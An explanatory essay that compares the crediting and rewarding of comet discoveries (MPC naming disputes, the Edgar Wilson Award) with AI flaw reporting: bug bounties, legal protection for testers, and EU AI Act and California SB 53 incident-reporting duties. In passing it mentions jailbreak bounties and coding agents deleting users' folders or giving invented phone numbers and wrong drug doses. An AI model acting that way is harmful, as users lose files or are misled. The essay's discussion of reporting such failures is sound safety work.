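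Disputes can continue even when everyone agrees on the facts of the discovery. In July 2026, Madeleine McLeod identified a comet in data from the Rubin Observatory and obtained further observations with another telescope. McLeod says a report from the Pan-STARRS survey came in first because the formal report had to wait for the MPC to set up a code. CBAT's director, Daniel Green, checked the time stamps and says Rubin's observations arrived shortly before Pan-STARRS's. The MPC credited Rubin in any case.

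The comet still had no name when the MPC announced it in August. Astronomers had long assumed that Rubin's comets would be named LSST, after its survey, but somebody had apparently appealed for this one to be named "McLeod". Green, who helps decide the names, had seen no appeal and suspected that Rubin's staff had taken the matter to the MPC instead. By 1 December the BAA Comet Section was listing the comet under LSST. The appeal was not unreasonable, since two other comets of 2026 are named after Gregory Leonard, who found them for a professional survey.

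Changing the rules privately causes trouble too. In an old letter published by the Royal Astronomical Society of Canada (RASC), the writer complains that the recipient had privately given new naming procedures to the team behind the Shoemaker-Levy comets, and asks that any change go through the IAU openly. An AI provider that pays for reports would do well to be equally open if it ever has to narrow its terms.

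The prospect of naming credit presumably makes people report quickly, but it also gives them a reason to keep a find secret until they have filed their claim. Sungrazer volunteers have the same incentive, since someone else can complete an inadequate report and take the credit. Yet Tan and Sam Deen keep searching public images even though they rarely get naming credit for it, so personal credit can't be amateurs' only motive.

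### The Edgar Wilson Award

Amateurs who discovered comets could once hope for money as well as having the comet named after them. Edgar Wilson, a Kentucky businessman, left funds for an annual award to these amateurs, and the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory administers it. For many years the finders shared $20,000. To qualify, they had to be acting as amateurs and using privately owned amateur equipment.

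The terms of the Edgar Wilson Award changed in October 2020. According to the Minor Planet Center's *Edgar Wilson Award Information*, the observatory must now spend the money on training programmes for amateurs and honour discoverers with a plaque.

Alain Maury of the MAPS team objects strongly in San Pedro de Atacama Celestial Explorations' *Edgar Wilson award fund missapropriation by SAO's Center for Astrophysics*. He argues that Wilson's will clearly called for a cash prize. He also says that the observatory received about $250,000 from the trust between 2018 and 2024, but that none of the discoverers he asked had received a plaque or heard of any training. According to Maury, the Center for Astrophysics replied that it had continued to send plaques and that the money still served the award's purpose. His page is one side's version of the dispute, and he has an obvious interest in the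 outcome because he thinks eight comets found by his programme should have earned the award.

The end of the cash prize had no visible effect on the number of comets. The Minor Planet Center's *Edgar Wilson Award Winners* lists seven comets for the two years to June 2020 and 14 for the next four years, or 3.5 a year in both periods. These numbers are small, and some amateurs may not have known the money had stopped. Maury at first thought the trust had run out of funds.

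The prize was also never large compared with the cost of the search. Maury estimates that an amateur now needs about $20,000 of equipment to have a chance, and he has spent about $140,000 himself. A share of the prize could still help someone already committed, since Maury says the number of computers he can afford limits his survey.

### Bounties for AI flaws

Bug bounties pay people for reporting flaws, and AI companies mostly designed theirs for security researchers. Google defines four kinds of prompt-based attack, pays for only three, and sends complaints about harmful content to a different channel. Anthropic has run a bounty for safety flaws in its models and expanded it in August 2024. OpenAI's programme is broader than most because it covers some harmful actions by the company's agents as well as attacks on them.

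Ordinary users can therefore claim few rewards. Someone whose coding agent deleted a folder might qualify under OpenAI's programme if they can show material harm, but a user who got a subtly wrong drug dose, a recipe containing peanuts or an invented phone number probably would not qualify anywhere. Stanford CRFM recommended in 2025 that companies extend their bounties from security to safety and trustworthiness, which might cover some of these failures.

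Bounties influence what people look for, as the $50 jailbreaks at DEF CON showed, and when they report it. Under OpenAI's 50% rule, a researcher with an attack that works one time in five has a reason to keep it private and improve it until it works half the time. The rule saves the company work, but users remain exposed in the meantime, and the researcher ends up with a more dangerous attack. A smaller payment for the early version would remove much of this incentive. If a company pays only people who promise not to publish, the bounty can also keep them quiet about a failure that users should know about.

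Paying only the first reporter works poorly when the evidence comes from many people. If 40 users report invented phone numbers, the first report alone shows very little, and the pattern appears only with the other 39. The rules for naming comets offer a partial solution. If one person discovers an apparent asteroid and another notices that it is a comet, the name can honour both, provided nobody had suspected anything unusual before. A bounty could likewise be split between whoever filed the first adequate report and whoever found the pattern or the cause, such as Stella Laurenzo, who analysed thousands of Claude Code sessions.

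Few users would want a failure named after them, especially if it happened in a conversation about their marriage or health. Most would probably value a reply more. Some patients told researchers that nothing had come of their earlier reports of side effects. A provider could easily avoid this complaint by messaging all 40 users once it has fixed the phone numbers, telling them what was wrong and when the problem began. Unlike a cash reward, this message would give users little reason to exaggerate or send extra reports.

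### Legal protection for testers

Someone who regenerates a chatbot's answer ten times is unlikely to get into legal trouble, but confirming a failure that happens once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 attempts, which a person would normally automate. As Stanford CRFM points out, a provider's terms of service may prohibit "automatic data collection" or "reverse engineering", and a broad reading of these terms can deter honest testers.

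Stanford CRFM asks providers to offer a safe harbour. A provider would publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against researchers unless evidence shows they broke them. Longpre and his co-authors have written legal language that companies can adopt. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described this protection as essential.

Even a well-written promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it, not a prosecutor or another company whose website the tester's agent damaged. The provider could also close the tester's account without breaking its promise, so the rules should cover accounts as well. Whistleblower laws are of little use to an outside tester. California's, for example, protects employees of AI developers who report certain risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

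No company can make it legal to possess child sexual abuse material. European law now leaves narrow room for testing whether an AI system would produce it. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) mentions that a defence under national law can cover legitimate testing of a system's compliance, but whether it does depends on the country. An ordinary user who encounters such material should therefore stop and go to the authorities rather than try to reproduce it.

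### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) said that this duty would apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a new regulation, has since complicated that date.

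The Omnibus postpones the sections that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do, though it does not postpone Article 73 by name. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The most natural reading is that Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026 but will have little practical force until December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also gives the later dates for high-risk obligations in general. These obligations will mostly not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly.

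Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. They will come from companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and from providers of high-risk systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the provider's country. It can also act on complaints about the systems it supervises, even before it opens a formal investigation.

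Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty applies whether or not anyone uses the models in a high-risk system. At present, Article 55 is more likely than Article 73 to apply to a popular chatbot.

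User reports gained a more direct legal role on 2 December 2026, when new EU bans took effect on AI systems that produce sexual abuse material showing children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans can apply even to a system built for other purposes, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, those safeguards include measures to correct observed or reported misuse. A provider that ignores a well-documented report could therefore find it harder to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

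Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, both developers and members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" through a portal linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists several such incidents, including loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury. The loss of all a user's files would probably not qualify.

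Developers have 15 days from discovering such an incident to report it to the Office, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Since the 15 days run from discovery, a user's report to the company could start that period. This is good for the public, but it gives a careless company a reason not to look too closely at its reports.

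The portal needs to ask for only four things, according to the text of the law published on Counsel Stack: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of the model. A member of the public will rarely know the last of these. The list doesn't include the model's name, its version or a transcript, so anyone filing a report should put these in the description.
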